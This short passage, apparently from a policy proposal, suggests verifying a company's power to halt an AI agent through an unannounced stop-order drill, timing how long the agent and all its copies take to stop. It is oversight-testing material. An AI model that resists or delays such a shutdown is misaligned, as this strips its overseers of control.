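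The proposal offers a useful test of whether such a power is real: whether anyone has ever used it or tried it out in front of an independent observer. A supervisor could arrange a trial before any emergency by choosing a harmless internal agent, giving the company an unannounced order to stop it, and measuring how long the agent and all its copies take to stop running.
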